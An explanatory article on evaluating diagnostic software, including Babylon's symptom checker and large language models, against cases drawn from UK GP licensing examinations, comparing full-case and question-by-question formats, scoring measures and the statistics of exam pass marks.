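# Testing diagnostic AI on UK GP licensing-exam cases, given in full or question by question

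## The UK general practice licensing examinations

A general practitioner (GP) is the doctor most people in the United Kingdom see first, whatever the complaint. To practise as a GP without supervision, a doctor must complete a training programme and pass the assessments for Membership of the Royal College of General Practitioners (MRCGP). One is a written paper, in which a typical question describes a patient's case in a few lines and the candidate picks an answer. Another is a series of consultations with actors, in which the candidate hears a complaint and must ask questions to get most of the other details of the case.

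Academic researchers and developers of diagnostic software have used cases from both examinations, or cases modelled on them, to measure how well a program diagnoses. Written cases suit a full-case format, in which the program receives all the information about the patient at the start. Consultation cases allow a question-by-question format, in which the program receives only the presenting complaint (the problem the patient comes in with) and must ask for everything else. How relevant a score in either format is to fitness to work as a GP depends partly on what doctors must do to pass.

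### What a doctor must pass

The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), which sets the standard for GP training, divides the MRCGP into three assessments, whose purposes Withnall describes in *MRCGP Annual Report covering 2024/25*. The Applied Knowledge Test (AKT) is a computer-based paper on the knowledge a GP needs. In the Simulated Consultation Assessment (SCA), candidates consult online with actors, and examiners judge how well they combine clinical, professional and communication skills. Workplace-based assessment continues throughout training. Supervisors watch the trainee with real patients and gather evidence on matters that neither examination assesses well, such as professional behaviour. A doctor who completes all three assessments and an approved training programme can apply to the General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors, for a certificate of completion of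 training.

In the academic year 2024/25, 5,362 candidates sat the AKT and 5,094 sat the SCA. Withnall reports that candidates' scores on the two correlate only moderately. Only doctors in UK GP training, or within twelve months of leaving it, can enter, so no program can sit the MRCGP itself. When a company announces that its software has taken "the GP exam", the software has taken a test assembled from the examination's cases, practice material or imitations.

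### The Applied Knowledge Test

Until July 2025 the AKT had 200 items and lasted 190 minutes. In January 2025 the RCGP announced a shorter version, and since October 2025 candidates have answered 160 items in 160 minutes, which raises the time per item from 57 seconds to one minute. The mix of items did not change. Of the 160 items, 128 (80%) test clinical knowledge, 16 (10%) test evidence-based practice, and 16 (10%) test the organisation and management of primary care. The evidence-based practice items involve reading trial results, graphs and statistics.

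The AKT includes single-best-answer items, which give one case and a short list of options, and extended matching items, in which several cases share one longer list. It also has multiple-best-answer and free-text items. Each correct answer earns one mark, and wrong answers lose no marks. Experienced GPs write the questions, according to RCGP's *AKT General FAQs* (2025), and psychometricians (specialists in the statistics of testing) check how each question performed after every sitting.

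Not all the clinical items are diagnostic. In its feedback on the July 2026 sitting, the RCGP (2026) advised candidates to expect questions on the most likely diagnosis, the one investigation that would best confirm it, and the next step in management. Sometimes the right answer is not to test, prescribe or refer. Nearly a third of questions can have a significant therapeutic component. Questions on examination findings generally come with photographs, of the retina for instance, which text-only software cannot interpret. The published results give a single figure for clinical knowledge, combining diagnosis and treatment, so 80% is an upper limit on the diagnostic share of the paper and the true share is clearly lower.

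The following question is invented, in the style of a single-best-answer item:

> A 68-year-old woman has had aching and stiffness in both shoulders and both hips for four weeks. The stiffness lasts more than an hour each morning, and she has trouble lifting her arms to wash her hair. She has no headache, jaw pain or visual disturbance. Her muscle strength is normal and she has no swollen joints. Her erythrocyte sedimentation rate, a blood marker of inflammation, is 64 mm/hour (raised). Her creatine kinase, a marker of muscle damage, and her thyroid function are normal. What is the SINGLE MOST likely diagnosis?
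>
> A. Fibromyalgia
> B. Hypothyroidism
> C. Osteoarthritis
> D. Polymyalgia rheumatica
> E. Polymyositis

The answer is D. Normal thyroid tests rule out B, normal strength and creatine kinase make E very unlikely, and the raised inflammatory marker does not fit A or C. The candidate needs to know what each finding means, but does not have to think of asking about headaches, test the patient's strength or choose the right blood tests.

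The description of the woman is a vignette, a short written account of a patient used as a test case. Without the five options, a doctor would draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain the symptoms, usually in order of likelihood. Diagnostic programs commonly produce the same kind of list. Researchers score it against a reference answer, the diagnosis that the test writers count as correct. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is first on the program's list, and top-3 accuracy is the share in which it is among the first three. A program that listed polymyositis, polymyalgia rheumatica and hypothyroidism, in that order, would get this case wrong on the top-1 measure and right on the top-3 measure.

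Some programs also give triage advice, which covers how urgently the patient needs care and where to seek it. A program can get the triage right and the diagnosis wrong, or the reverse. If the same woman had a new headache and sudden loss of vision, a doctor would suspect giant cell arteritis, a related inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness, and would send her to hospital the same day. A program that diagnosed polymyalgia rheumatica and advised a routine appointment would have identified part of her illness, but the delay in treatment would put her sight at risk.

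### How the AKT gets its pass mark

The RCGP sets the AKT pass mark using a modified Angoff procedure, according to its *AKT Standard Setting and Maintenance FAQs* (2025). It does not pass a fixed proportion of candidates or require a fixed percentage of marks. The panel of judges includes GP trainers, examiners, newly qualified GPs and trainees who have already passed. For every question on a paper, each judge estimates how likely a "just passing candidate" is to answer correctly. Each question is worth one mark, so a judge's estimates add up to the score he or she expects from such a candidate. For example, estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on three questions give an expected score of two out of three. The RCGP averages these totals across the panel and adds one standard error of measurement, an allowance for the imprecision of any test score, which was about five marks on the July 2026 paper.

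The panel meets at least once every three years. Between meetings, the RCGP applies the same standard to new papers using item response theory, a statistical model that places question difficulty and candidate ability on one scale. Questions reused from earlier papers link the new ones to that scale. The passing standard is a fixed point on the scale, and each paper's pass mark is the score a candidate at that point would get.

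The pass mark changes with the difficulty of the paper. It was 145 out of 200 (72.5%) in RCGP's *October 2024 feedback report* (2024) and 138 out of 200 (69%) in the RCGP (2025) feedback on the July 2025 sitting. On the shorter paper it was 108 out of 160 (67.5%) in RCGP's *January 2026 feedback report* (2026) and 112 out of 160 (70%) in July 2026, when the average score was 75% and 73% of candidates passed. A program's score of 70% on some other collection of AKT-style questions therefore cannot be called a pass or a fail until someone has worked out how hard those questions are on the RCGP's scale.

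### From the CSA to the SCA

The consultation examination has changed twice since 2020, and studies of software use different versions of it. The original was the Clinical Skills Assessment (CSA), taken at the RCGP's examination centre in London. It was an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which every candidate meets the same scripted patients and examiners mark to a common scheme. According to Bradford VTS, a website for GP trainees, Ronald Harden first described the OSCE in the *British Medical Journal* in 1975. A CSA candidate saw 13 patients for ten minutes each and might have to examine them physically. An external review in 2017 found both the CSA and the AKT fit for purpose, according to the RCGP (2018).

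The pandemic stopped the CSA in March 2020. GP Frontline's *The first six months of the SCA* (2024) describes how the RCGP built a replacement, the Recorded Consultation Assessment (RCA), in eleven weeks. Candidates submitted recordings of 13 of their own consultations with real patients, chosen from six months of work. The RCGP itself calls the RCA unstandardised. The RCA allowed new GPs to keep qualifying, but each candidate had a different set of patients and the cases had no scripts, so it produced no fixed cases that a researcher could use to test a program.

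The SCA brought back actors and standard cases in November 2023, and the RCGP adapted CSA cases for the new exam where it could. A software test built on CSA cases therefore still resembles the current exam, except that the CSA included physical examination and had shorter consultations.

SCA candidates sit in a GP surgery, usually the one where they work, and conduct twelve 12-minute consultations online, with three minutes between them. Most are by video, and the rest are audio only. *SCA Advice from Examiners*, a guidance page for GP trainers by Holdsworth and Kerr, gives the number of audio cases as three. Professional role-players play a patient, a parent or carer, or sometimes a colleague. A senior examiner briefs them beforehand so that each case looks the same to every candidate, but they also respond to what the candidate does. The RCGP does not give candidates a script or a preferred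 consultation model.

Candidates first read some written notes on each case, and Holdsworth and Kerr list asking for history that is already in the notes among the things that annoy examiners. The RCGP selects cases from categories that include new and unexplained illness, but also prescribing, test results, end-of-life care and professional dilemmas, so not every case has a diagnosis to find. Anyone who builds a diagnostic benchmark from these cases has to pick the ones that do, and the benchmark therefore covers a narrower range of cases than the examination.

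The RCGP leaves physical examination to workplace-based assessment, where supervisors observe trainees examining real patients in categories such as the respiratory, abdominal and neurological systems. According to Withnall, 47% of the trainees who finished in June and July 2025 had an observed examination on record in all seven categories, up from 28% of those who finished the previous summer. Because doctors cannot physically examine the patient in the SCA, it is easier to imitate in software than the CSA was, and a program that can only converse is at no disadvantage.

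### Marking a consultation

Examiners watch the recordings some days later. Each of the twelve cases goes to a different examiner, who has first attended a meeting to agree how to mark that case and who then, by Holdsworth and Kerr's account, marks about 60 candidates on it over the following week. The examiner awards one of four grades (clear pass, pass, fail, clear fail) in each of three domains. RCGP's *Marking and results for the SCA* sets out what a passing candidate does in each:

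- Data gathering and diagnosis: the candidate collects relevant information systematically, checks for warning signs of serious illness, forms a suitable differential diagnosis and revises it as new facts emerge.
- Clinical management and medical complexity: the candidate proposes safe treatment, referral and follow-up, and copes with uncertainty and with several illnesses at once.
- Relating to others: the candidate explores the patient's concerns and preferences, explains clearly and reaches a plan that both can accept.

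The pass mark comes from a different procedure than the one for the AKT, called borderline regression. Besides the three domain grades, the examiner gives an overall judgement of the candidate in that case: pass, bare pass, bare fail or fail. Statisticians then plot every candidate's marks for the case against these judgements, fit a straight line, and read off the mark that belongs to a candidate on the border. With invented numbers, if the line predicts 4.5 marks for a bare fail and 6.5 for a bare pass, the border lies at 5.5. A hard case, on which even competent candidates collect few marks, gets a low pass mark. What counts in the end is the total over the twelve cases, so a candidate can fall short on several and still pass. (A group of psychometricians has disputed how the RCGP calculates the examination's reliability, according to Pulse's *MRCGP assessment pass mark too low, academics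 tell GMC*.)

The Academy of Medical Royal Colleges' *Guidance for standard setting* classes Angoff as a test-centred method because the judges work from the questions and an imagined candidate. Researchers testing software could therefore convene an Angoff panel for any set of written questions. Borderline regression is examinee-centred and needs the marks of real candidates whom examiners have judged on the same case, so a developer cannot use it to set a pass mark from consultation scripts alone.

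### How much of the SCA mark concerns diagnosis

The RCGP reports SCA scores out of 126, or 10.5 marks for each of the twelve cases. Holdsworth and Kerr say each of the three domains is marked from 0 to 3, which gives only 9 marks per case and 108 in all. The other 1.5 marks per case must come from weighting. The RCGP confirms that clinical management counts for more than the other two domains but does not say by how much. If the other two keep their 3 marks each, clinical management must be worth 4.5, one and a half times its raw value.

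| Domain | Marks per case | Marks over 12 cases | Share of 126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data gathering and diagnosis | 3 | 36 | 28.6% |
| Clinical management and medical complexity | 4.5 | 54 | 42.9% |
| Relating to others | 3 | 36 | 28.6% |

Two further pieces of evidence support this split. The highest scores that the RCGP lists include 116.5 and 117.5, and a weight of 1.5 applied to whole-number grades would produce such half marks. Open Exam Prep, a practice-question site, also gives 4.5, 3 and 3, though it is a weak authority. However, *Exam Tips*, from the revision site Scarevision, reports that the RCGP sets the weighting separately for each examination. If so, the variation has not changed the total, which was 126 in every sitting from November 2023 to October 2025. The figure of about 29% for data gathering and diagnosis is inferred, though the inference is sound.

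The RCGP weighted the SCA towards management because the doctors and trainers it asked when designing the exam said management should be the main focus of the consultation.

Candidates receive no separate mark for naming the right condition, because diagnosis and history-taking share a single grade. Examiners criticise history-taking more often than diagnosis. In 2024/25, 57% of candidates received at least one comment that they had gathered too little information for a safe assessment. Examiners criticised 39% for generating or testing a differential diagnosis poorly, and 31% for an illogical, incorrect or incomplete decision or diagnosis. The most common criticism, which 73% received, concerned prescribing. A wrong diagnosis can also lose a candidate marks in other domains, because a doctor who has mistaken the illness will probably propose the wrong treatment.

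A program that took a perfect history and named the right condition in every case, but did nothing else, would score 36 marks. In the first SCA sitting, in November 2023, the mean score was 83 and a third of the candidates failed.

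## What a full case tests and what question-by-question history-taking tests

The SCA gives a single grade for data gathering and diagnosis, but finding out the facts about a patient and working out what they mean are different tasks. Researchers who test software can separate the two tasks by running the same case twice, once in full and once question by question.

### The parts of a case

Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues (2026), in *Hx2Dx*, describe both formats formally. They built a benchmark for large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, from 1,000 case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case has four parts:

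- An opening referral (x₀), which is one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint.
- A patient script (S), which holds everything the patient could plausibly report: symptoms and their timing, past illnesses, medicines, family and social history.
- A registry of results (R), which holds the examination findings, blood tests, scans and other investigations in the original report.
- A reference diagnosis (d*), which the program never sees.

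In the full-case format, the program receives x₀, S and R together and returns a diagnosis. In the question-by-question format, it starts with only x₀. At each turn it can ask the patient a question, request an examination or test, or end the encounter with a diagnosis. Answers come from S and results from R. The program can base each move on all the information it has received so far, and it has to decide when it has enough. Ravenda and colleagues force a diagnosis after 50 turns, so that no program can succeed by ordering every test.

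S and R contain everything the program could have discovered, so the two runs differ only in how the program gets the evidence. The gathering loss is full-case accuracy minus question-by-question accuracy on the same cases. A program that correctly diagnoses 80 of 100 cases from the full text and 50 by asking questions has a gathering loss of 30 percentage points.

Ravenda and colleagues attribute all of this difference to evidence gathering, which is a little too strong, because a program in a long conversation also has to keep track of what it has been told. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cite earlier work in which language models did worse when a task stretched over many turns. Some of the loss may therefore come from facts that the program obtained and then mishandled. In a further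 experiment, Ravenda and colleagues removed the diagnoses from one model's conversations and asked the other models to diagnose from the same transcripts. Differences between models in that experiment cannot come from the questions, because every model had the same ones.

Benchmarks also differ in what happens when a program requests something that the case does not contain. In Hx2Dx, Ravenda and colleagues report the test as unavailable. This adds no findings to the case, but a program that finds a biopsy result on file can infer that the patient's doctors thought a biopsy worth doing. In VivaBench, built by Chiu and colleagues, standard laboratory values that the case does not mention come back normal, which adds findings that nobody recorded.

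In a case modelled on the Simulated Consultation Assessment (SCA), the only results available are those in the candidate's notes, so nearly everything depends on what the patient discloses and how.

### What the patient volunteers

A published vignette shows how a script can control what a patient discloses. In 2018, the British company Babylon Health tested its symptom checker on cases, some based on AKT and CSA practice material. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018) reported the tests and printed one of the company's other vignettes in full. The patient is a 35-year-old man with allergic rhinitis (inflammation of the nose caused by an allergy, as in hay fever).

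| When the information comes out | What the patient reports |
|---|---|
| At the start | Sneezing and a stuffy nose |
| On open questioning | It happens every spring and can be worse after going outdoors. He also has itchy eyes and a runny nose. |
| Only if asked directly | Occasional cough, itchy throat, frequent throat clearing, red eyes with a little mucus, and feeling generally unwell. No fever, chills or difficulty breathing. Benadryl, an antihistamine, helps but makes him sleepy. |

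The vignette also lists childhood asthma, healthy parents and no known drug allergies, under separate headings that do not specify when the patient should mention them.

A doctor who asks "Can you tell me more about that?" hears about the spring and the outdoors, and hay fever becomes the leading diagnosis before the doctor has asked anything specific. Most of the facts in the bottom row help confirm hay fever or exclude something else. A fever would suggest an infection, and difficulty breathing would matter in a man who once had asthma. A program limited to specific questions has a harder task, because it learns about the season only if it asks about it.

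When Babylon ran its system on 36 cases from CSA revision books, the testers supplied a fact only if the system would ask about it directly. If they had treated the rhinitis vignette this way, the contents of the middle row would have moved to the bottom row. In this respect, the test was harder than a consultation with the same patient.

A patient who talks too freely causes the opposite problem. Ravenda and colleagues point out that if an open question released most of the script, the question-by-question format would become much like the full-case format, and a program that asked "Anything else?" would do as well as one that asked good questions. Their simulated patient therefore answers briefly and only what the program asked. Real patients vary in how much they volunteer, and a good GP uses what they offer. The gathering loss thus depends on the patient script as well as the program,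 and the same program can have different losses on two benchmarks if the patients in one are more talkative.

### Choosing a question

Babylon's system was designed to choose the follow-up questions that would provide the most information for confirming or ruling out a disease. Information has an exact meaning here. If a patient has one of two conditions, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty about which one it is, in bits, is

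H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

H is 1 when the two conditions are equally likely and 0 when the diagnosis is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer, weighting each possible answer by its probability.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 patients with a certain complaint have diagnosis A and 20 have diagnosis B, so the initial uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The program can ask two yes-or-no questions.

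| | Patients with A who answer yes | Patients with B who answer yes | Probability of B after yes | Probability of B after no | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.36 bits |
| Question 2 | 50% | 60% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.005 bits |

On question 1, 8 patients with A and 18 with B answer yes. The probability of B is therefore 18/26, or 0.69, after a yes and 2/74, or 0.03, after a no. The uncertainty is 0.89 bits after a yes and 0.18 after a no. A yes raises the uncertainty from its starting value of 0.72 bits, because it favours B when A had been more likely, but 74 of the 100 patients answer no. The average uncertainty after an answer is 0.26 × 0.89 + 0.74 × 0.18 = 0.36 bits, so the gain is 0.72 − 0.36 = 0.36 bits. The same calculation gives about 0.005 bits for question 2, because patients with A and patients with B answer it nearly the same way.

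For a patient who would answer yes to both questions, a program with the full case compares 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.108 for B with 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.040 for A. (This assumes that the two answers are independent among patients with the same disease.) The probability of B is 0.108/0.148, or 0.73, so the program names B. A program that asks only question 2 gives B a probability of 0.23 and names A. Its inference is sound, and it would have named B if it had also known the answer to question 1.

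Over all 100 patients, the full-case program gets 90 right, 72 with A and 18 with B. The program that asks only question 2 names A every time and gets 80 right. Its gathering loss is only 10 points, even though it misdiagnoses every patient with B. On a test with 50 cases of each condition, the full-case program would still score 90%, but the other program would score 50%, a loss of 40 points. Case mix matters in practice because test sets often contain more rare conditions than a GP would see. Razzaki and colleagues deliberately chose a mixture of common and rare conditions.

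A program that asked only question 1 would also get 90 right, so one well-chosen question can remove the loss. If the answer is no, question 2 cannot change the leading diagnosis and the program can safely stop. Stopping before question 1 would be premature closure, the medical term for settling on a diagnosis before looking for evidence that could overturn it. Chiu and colleagues used a language model to sort 738 failures on their benchmark by cause. The model classed 291 as premature closure, 348 as poor choice of hypotheses and 90 as inadequate investigations. The counts are rough because a model did the sorting, but they suggest that stopping too early is a common fault.

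A good history-taker does more than maximise information. If a dangerous condition has a probability of 1%, the uncertainty about whether the patient has it is only 0.08 bits, so no question can resolve more than that on average. A program that always chose the largest gain would ask question 1 first and might never ask about the dangerous condition. A GP would still ask the woman with stiff shoulders and hips about headaches and her eyesight, in case she has giant cell arteritis. Babylon's system addressed this partly by weighing each disease's likelihood against the harm it could do when giving triage advice, and partly by using fixed rules for "red-flag" symptoms that need urgent treatment. An RCGP examiner gives credit for checking warning signs even when they turn out to be absent, as they usually do, but top-1 accuracy doesn't measure this.

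### What the author of a full case has already done

A vignette writer knows the diagnosis from the start and chooses what to include accordingly. In the AKT-style question about polymyalgia rheumatica, the patient "has no headache, jaw pain or visual disturbance". The reader learns both that these symptoms are absent and that somebody considered giant cell arteritis. The normal creatine kinase result likewise shows that somebody considered muscle disease. Babylon instructed the people writing its in-house vignettes to include absent symptoms that a doctor would be likely to ask about. A program that receives such a case in full gets part of the writer's differential diagnosis along with the facts.

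Answer options help further, because a doctor who would never have thought of polymyalgia rheumatica can recognise it in a list of five. They also reward guessing, since the AKT does not deduct marks for wrong answers. On a paper of only five-option questions, someone who knew 60% of the answers and guessed the rest at random would average 68%, compared with 60% without options.

The full text of a hospital case may include a test that establishes the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that their full-case version includes investigations that can point to the diagnosis by themselves. A *New England Journal* case may depend on a biopsy that a GP would never have, whereas a GP examination case usually depends on the history and a few simple tests. The loss from having to gather information question by question in hospital cases is therefore a poor guide to the loss in GP cases.

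The full-case format is still better for some purposes. It gives every program the same evidence and needs no simulated patient, whose behaviour might distort the result. It also resembles one real use of the software, in which a doctor who has already taken the history types in a summary and asks for a second opinion. The doctor has already filtered the evidence, so the program only has to interpret it well. When a program talks to patients before any doctor does, its own questions determine what evidence it will have.

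### Scoring the list of diagnoses

A program that offers ten possible diagnoses will include the right one more often than a program that offers two, even if it contains less medical knowledge. Razzaki and colleagues therefore reported two measures, recall and precision. When each case has one reference diagnosis, recall is the share of cases in which that diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. Precision is the share of the conditions on the list that are relevant. If only the reference diagnosis counts as relevant, a list of three that contains it has a precision of one third.

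A program that lists ten conditions in each of ten cases and includes the reference diagnosis nine times has a recall of 90%, but only 9 of its 100 suggestions are correct, so its precision is 9%. A program that lists two conditions in each of the same ten cases and includes the reference diagnosis eight times has a recall of 80% and a precision of 8 out of 20, or 40%. The F1 score combines the two measures as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 16% for the first program and 53% for the second.

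Doctors balance recall and precision differently. Of the seven GPs in Babylon's study, one had a recall of 90% and a precision of 34%, while another had 84% and 57%. Babylon's program displayed a condition when its probability and severity together met a threshold, so the developers could trade precision for recall by moving the threshold, without changing the program's medical knowledge. Comparing two programs' recall means little unless their lists are of similar length. Top-3 accuracy deals with this by counting only the first three conditions, but a program that names one condition gets the same credit for a hit as a program that names three.

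Precision can also penalise careful doctors. A doctor may list giant cell arteritis for the woman with stiff shoulders because it needs excluding, and that counts as an error. Razzaki and colleagues accept that 100% precision is unlikely, and even undesirable, when the doctor has no test results.

Chiu and colleagues apply the same two measures to the questions. Precision is the share of the requested information that was relevant to the diagnosis, and recall is the share of the relevant information that the program requested. If a case contains eight relevant facts and a program requests five facts, four of them relevant, its precision is 80% and its recall 50%. The six language models they tested generally had higher precision than recall, so most of what they asked for was relevant, but they missed much of the relevant information. These measures are closer than diagnostic accuracy to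 the RCGP's standard for data gathering, but they omit some of what a GP examiner looks for, such as psychological and social information that places the problem in context but seldom changes the diagnosis.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

In the invented example, the program that asks only question 2 is right about 80 patients out of 100, and it would be right about the same 80 if it asked nothing, because A is common. A program can also name the right condition because the options suggested it or because the case was in its training data. Ravenda and colleagues note that their cases go back more than three decades and that some may have been in the models' training data. Practice questions for the MRCGP are available in books and online, so they could be in training data too. Making the program ask for the facts piece by piece reduces this problem, since it never receives the full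 text at once, but does not remove it.

Sound reasoning can also end in a wrong diagnosis. The full-case program in the example makes perfect use of both answers, but it still misdiagnoses 10 patients because the diseases overlap. These are the 8 patients with A who answer yes to question 1 and the 2 with B who answer no.

A transcript helps a researcher tell these situations apart. It shows which alternatives the program tried to exclude and, unlike a final accuracy score, whether the program revised its hypotheses when an answer went against them. VivaBench makes this easier by requiring one diagnosis after the history and physical examination and another after the tests, each with a level of confidence. Chiu and colleagues found that the models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not those were correct.

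### How doctors' scores in the two formats compare

Withnall reports a correlation of r = 0.50 between AKT and SCA scores for 4,280 doctors who first took the SCA in 2024/25, using each doctor's first attempt at both examinations. Withnall's *MRCGP Annual Report covering 2023-24* gives a correlation of 0.46 for 4,347 doctors the year before. If interpreting a written case, as in the AKT, drew on the same ability as conducting a consultation, as in the SCA, doctors' scores on the two would differ only by chance.

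A correlation of 1 would mean that AKT scores predicted SCA scores perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. With a correlation of 0.50, a doctor who scores one standard deviation above average on the AKT will score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on the SCA. AKT scores account for a quarter (0.50²) of the variance in SCA scores, and knowing a doctor's AKT score narrows the range of likely SCA scores by only about 13%.

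Part of the mismatch is measurement error. A doctor's mark depends to some extent on which questions or cases happen to come up, and such chance variation lowers the correlation between any two tests. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Reliability runs from 0, for marks that are pure chance, to 1, for marks that would come out the same every time. With assumed reliabilities of 0.9 for the AKT and 0.75 for the SCA, the corrected correlation is

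0.50 / √(0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 0.61.

The reliability value for the AKT rests on good evidence. The RCGP reports 0.90 for July 2025 (RCGP, 2025) and 0.91 for January 2026. The value for the SCA comes from its predecessor, the CSA. Wakeford, Denney and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-comparison of MRCGP & MRCP(UK) in a database linkage study*, give a reliability of about 0.75 for the CSA and 0.89 for the AKT of that time.

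The SCA's reliability has no agreed value because critics dispute how the RCGP calculates it. According to Pulse, they object that the College treats a candidate's 36 domain grades as independent when they come from only 12 consultations. The same examiner gives all three grades for a consultation after watching the same twelve minutes, so the grades are likely to agree for reasons unrelated to how the candidate would perform on another case. The critics conclude that the College overstates the reliability, while the College's chair defends the method as robust and evidence-based. The choice of value makes only a moderate difference to the corrected correlation, which would be 0.57 with a reliability of 0.85 and 0.68 with a reliability of 0.6. It would reach 1 only if the SCA's reliability were as low as 0.28.

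The correlation of 0.61 is only partly a comparison of interpreting facts with gathering them, because most of the SCA's marks concern management and communication, and a fifth of the AKT concerns evidence and organisation. Everyone in the sample had also already been selected for GP training, and such selection generally lowers correlations.

Wakeford and colleagues provide a second comparison, from 2,284 doctors who took parts of both the MRCGP and the MRCP(UK), the equivalent examination for hospital medicine. The MRCP(UK) has two written papers and a clinical examination called PACES. The correlations below are corrected for unreliability.

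| | MRCP(UK) Part 1 (written) | MRCP(UK) Part 2 (written) | PACES (clinical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AKT (written) | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| CSA (consultations) | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

Each GP examination correlated best with hospital examinations of the same kind, even though a different organisation set those on a different syllabus. In doctors at least, skill at consulting appears to be partly separate from medical knowledge.

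### From doctors to software

Some evidence links doctors' exam scores to the care their patients receive. Wakeford and colleagues cite a Québec study in which family doctors with higher licensing scores did better at screening and prescribing, and a US study in which higher scores were associated with lower mortality from heart attacks and heart failure. They conclude that postgraduate exams are probably valid predictors of how doctors behave in practice. The evidence is correlational and comes from exams other than the MRCGP, but it makes it reasonable to infer a doctor's competence from their score.

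Suppose a doctor and a program both score 75% on the same AKT questions. The doctor can almost certainly take a history at least passably, although no question tested it, because doctors learn much of their medicine by talking to patients. The program may have learned the same medicine entirely from text, in which case its score is no evidence that it can question a patient. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) makes a similar point about professional exams in general: people take them in a context that implies a certain level of training, and a model that answers correctly does not necessarily have the abilities of the people who pass.

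In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) model the score on a test item as X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ is the ability or trait the test is meant to measure, λ is how strongly the item reflects it, α is a constant for the item and ε is noise. Scores are comparable between two groups only if the test has measurement invariance, which means people with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores regardless of group. Test designers establish α and λ from human answers. Those values may not hold for a language model, and if they do not, equal scores need not indicate equal ability.

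Their worked example is a personality test, and the argument is more convincing there than for diagnosis. It is doubtful whether a program has a personality, but a diagnosis is right or wrong whoever makes it. If a program names the correct condition in 90% of new AKT-style cases, a tester can conclude that it can do that task without a theory of ability or knowledge of how the program works.

The argument is stronger against a claim such as "the program has the knowledge of a newly qualified GP". A doctor and a program could each get 120 of 160 questions right. The doctor's 40 errors might be mostly on questions that many doctors find hard, while the program's are scattered and include a few emergencies that 95% of doctors would recognise. The program would then be more dangerous despite having the same mark. The AKT pass mark does not guard against this, because the RCGP derives it entirely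 from judgements and data about human candidates. A researcher could look for the problem by checking whether the questions that separate strong doctors from weak ones also separate strong programs from weak ones.

The correlation between the AKT and the SCA does not carry over to software either, because it describes doctors. The relationship for programs has to be measured by testing programs. Across the seven language models that Ravenda and colleagues tested, full-case and question-by-question accuracy correlate at about 0.93, well above the figure for doctors. This gives some support for using full cases as a substitute, but much of the correlation comes from the gap between four stronger models and three weaker ones, and the model that ranked first on full cases ranked third when it had to ask questions. The correlation also does not reflect the drop in accuracy that all the models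 share, which ranged from 25 to 37 percentage points. Full-case scores may therefore be good enough for telling a strong model from a weak one while greatly overstating how often either would reach the right diagnosis by asking questions.

Examiners infer a doctor's competence from 160 questions and twelve consultations because they cannot take up more of the doctor's time. A program can work through thousands of cases in both formats, so its developers can measure its history-taking directly and have little reason to infer it from written answers.

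## Babylon's 2018 test on AKT and CSA cases

Babylon Health was a London company that offered video consultations with GPs and a symptom-checking chatbot. The chatbot asked users about their symptoms, listed possible causes and advised them where to seek care. In June 2018 the company's app for NHS patients, GP at Hand, had more than 50,000 users, according to *'High-performing' cyberdoc puts British GPs on defensive* (Jackson, 2018). That month Babylon announced that its software had scored 81% on questions from the MRCGP, compared with 72% for doctors.

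The evidence was in the paper by Razzaki and colleagues, most of whom worked for Babylon. They gave the software AKT-style cases in full and CSA-style cases question by question, an early use of both formats on one system. They also ran simulated consultations in which the software and seven GPs questioned the same patients. Babylon had not yet released the version they tested, so the results do not describe the chatbot NHS patients were using at the time.

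### How the software reached a diagnosis

The software reasoned with a Bayesian network, a type of probability model, rather than a language model. *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors* (Baker, Perov and colleagues, 2020), the later journal version of the paper, describes the network in more detail. Its three layers linked risk factors to the diseases they make more likely, and diseases to the symptoms they cause. Babylon took the frequency of each disease mainly from epidemiological data and asked medical experts to estimate how often each disease causes each symptom.

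A patient may have two diseases that cause the same symptom, so the network needs a rule for combining their effects. Babylon used one called noisy-OR, in which each disease has its own independent chance of causing the symptom. If hay fever gives 80% of sufferers a runny nose and a cold gives 90% one, a patient with both has a runny nose with probability 1 − (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.98. The rule also means that experts need to make only about 20 estimates for a symptom with 20 possible causes, rather than more than a million to cover every combination of causes.

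After each answer, the software updated the probability of every disease and chose its next question. For triage, it compared six actions: calling an ambulance, going to A&E, seeing a GP within six hours, seeing a GP within a week, visiting a pharmacy, and self-care. It recommended the action *a* with the lowest value of

Σ P(d) × H(d, a) + C(a).

Here P(d) is the probability of disease *d*, H(d, a) is the harm to a patient who has disease *d* and takes action *a*, and C(a) is a penalty that is higher for more urgent actions. Without C(a), little would have stopped the software from sending everyone to hospital.

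The model covered most of the conditions that UK GPs see, but no skin conditions, problems of pregnancy or illnesses of children.

### The AKT and CSA cases

For the AKT test, Razzaki and colleagues based 15 vignettes on the RCGP's online self-test for GPs and gave the software all the information in each. For the CSA test, they adapted 36 cases from two revision books, published in 2011 and 2016. The tester entered the presenting complaint and then supplied only the facts the software would ask for directly. Both tests measured top-3 accuracy.

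| | AKT cases | CSA cases |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Full case | Question by question |
| Number of cases | 15 | 36 |
| Reference diagnosis in top 3 | 13 | 27 |
| Top-3 accuracy | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| 95% interval | 62–96% | 59–86% |

The intervals, which the paper does not give, use Wilson's method for estimating a proportion from a small sample. Each covers the underlying success rates that fit the results reasonably well. With only 15 AKT cases, one more miss would have lowered the score to 80%.

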